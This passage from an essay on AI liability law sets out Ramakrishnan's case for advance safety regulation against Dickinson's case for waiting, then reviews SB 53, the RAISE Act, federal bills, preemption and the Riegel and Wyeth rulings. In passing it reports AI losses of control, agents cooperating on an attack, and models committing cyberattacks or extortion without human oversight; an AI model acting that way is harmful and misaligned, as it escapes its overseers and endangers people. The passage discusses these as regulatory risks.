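### Ramakrishnan and Dickinson on regulation in advance

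Ramakrishnan has changed his mind on this question. In a September 2024 Wall Street Journal article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he writes that they "are now emerging". He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and to give officials or independent firms the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

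His main reasons are the judgment-proof problem and the incentive that liability gives companies not to look for dangers. He suggests that a legislature could penalise companies that fail to investigate, and could also impose extra penalties after a catastrophe if the developer had not used a precaution that a comparable developer was using and that would plausibly have prevented it. That would encourage companies to copy each other's best safeguards. He doubts that this would be enough either.

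Dickinson's case against early legislation also applies to proposals of this kind, and he adds that such rules may lock in early designs. Waiting has advantages if legislators are likely to guess wrong. A legislature writing detailed chatbot safety rules in 2022 would probably not have considered hundreds of agents cooperating on an attack.

This reply is strong against rules that tell a company which tests to run, but weaker against rules that require it to let outsiders see what it is doing. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies less to disclosure rules, because a handful of companies hold most of what is known about the dangers of the most advanced models. Legislators would not need to understand the technology to require companies to report losses of control, and such a requirement would have covered all 80 incidents at OpenAI, not only the one that its target noticed.

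Dickinson has a stronger argument about regulatory capture, because a regulator would have to hire from the small group of experts with ties to the industry. But courts need the same people as witnesses, so they would have the same problem. His preference for waiting also assumes that mistakes are survivable. He can reasonably say that predictions of disaster have often been wrong, and he gives many historical examples of panic over harmless inventions. Some rules in advance are still justified if a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster is realistic, though waiting is reasonable if the true chance is a thousand times lower.

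### Statutes and bills that would change liability

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go some way towards what Ramakrishnan wants by requiring large developers to publish their safety protocols. In California the protocols must cover catastrophic risks, which expressly include a model carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Both acts work mainly through disclosure, and neither compensates victims. They could still affect lawsuits, because a company that breaks its own published protocol gives plaintiffs useful evidence of carelessness.

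Other measures, like AB 316, change liability directly. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue over defective designs and missing warnings. It would settle nationally whether AI systems are products, a question Judge Conway decided for one case in Orlando. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis had introduced three months earlier, would instead protect developers from many suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about those models.

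Congress could also preempt, or override, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws. Measures aimed at AI-specific laws threaten statutes like SB 53 and AB 316 more than they threaten ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone.

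A federal AI safety law could displace ordinary tort suits, depending on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot bring state tort claims over the design of a medical device that went through the federal government's full approval process, because the statute barred states from adding requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost her arm sue a drug company over a label that the same agency had approved, because Congress had written no such clause for prescription drugs. If an AI statute barred states from adding requirements but set weak safety rules itself, injured people could lose their right to sue and get little protection in return.
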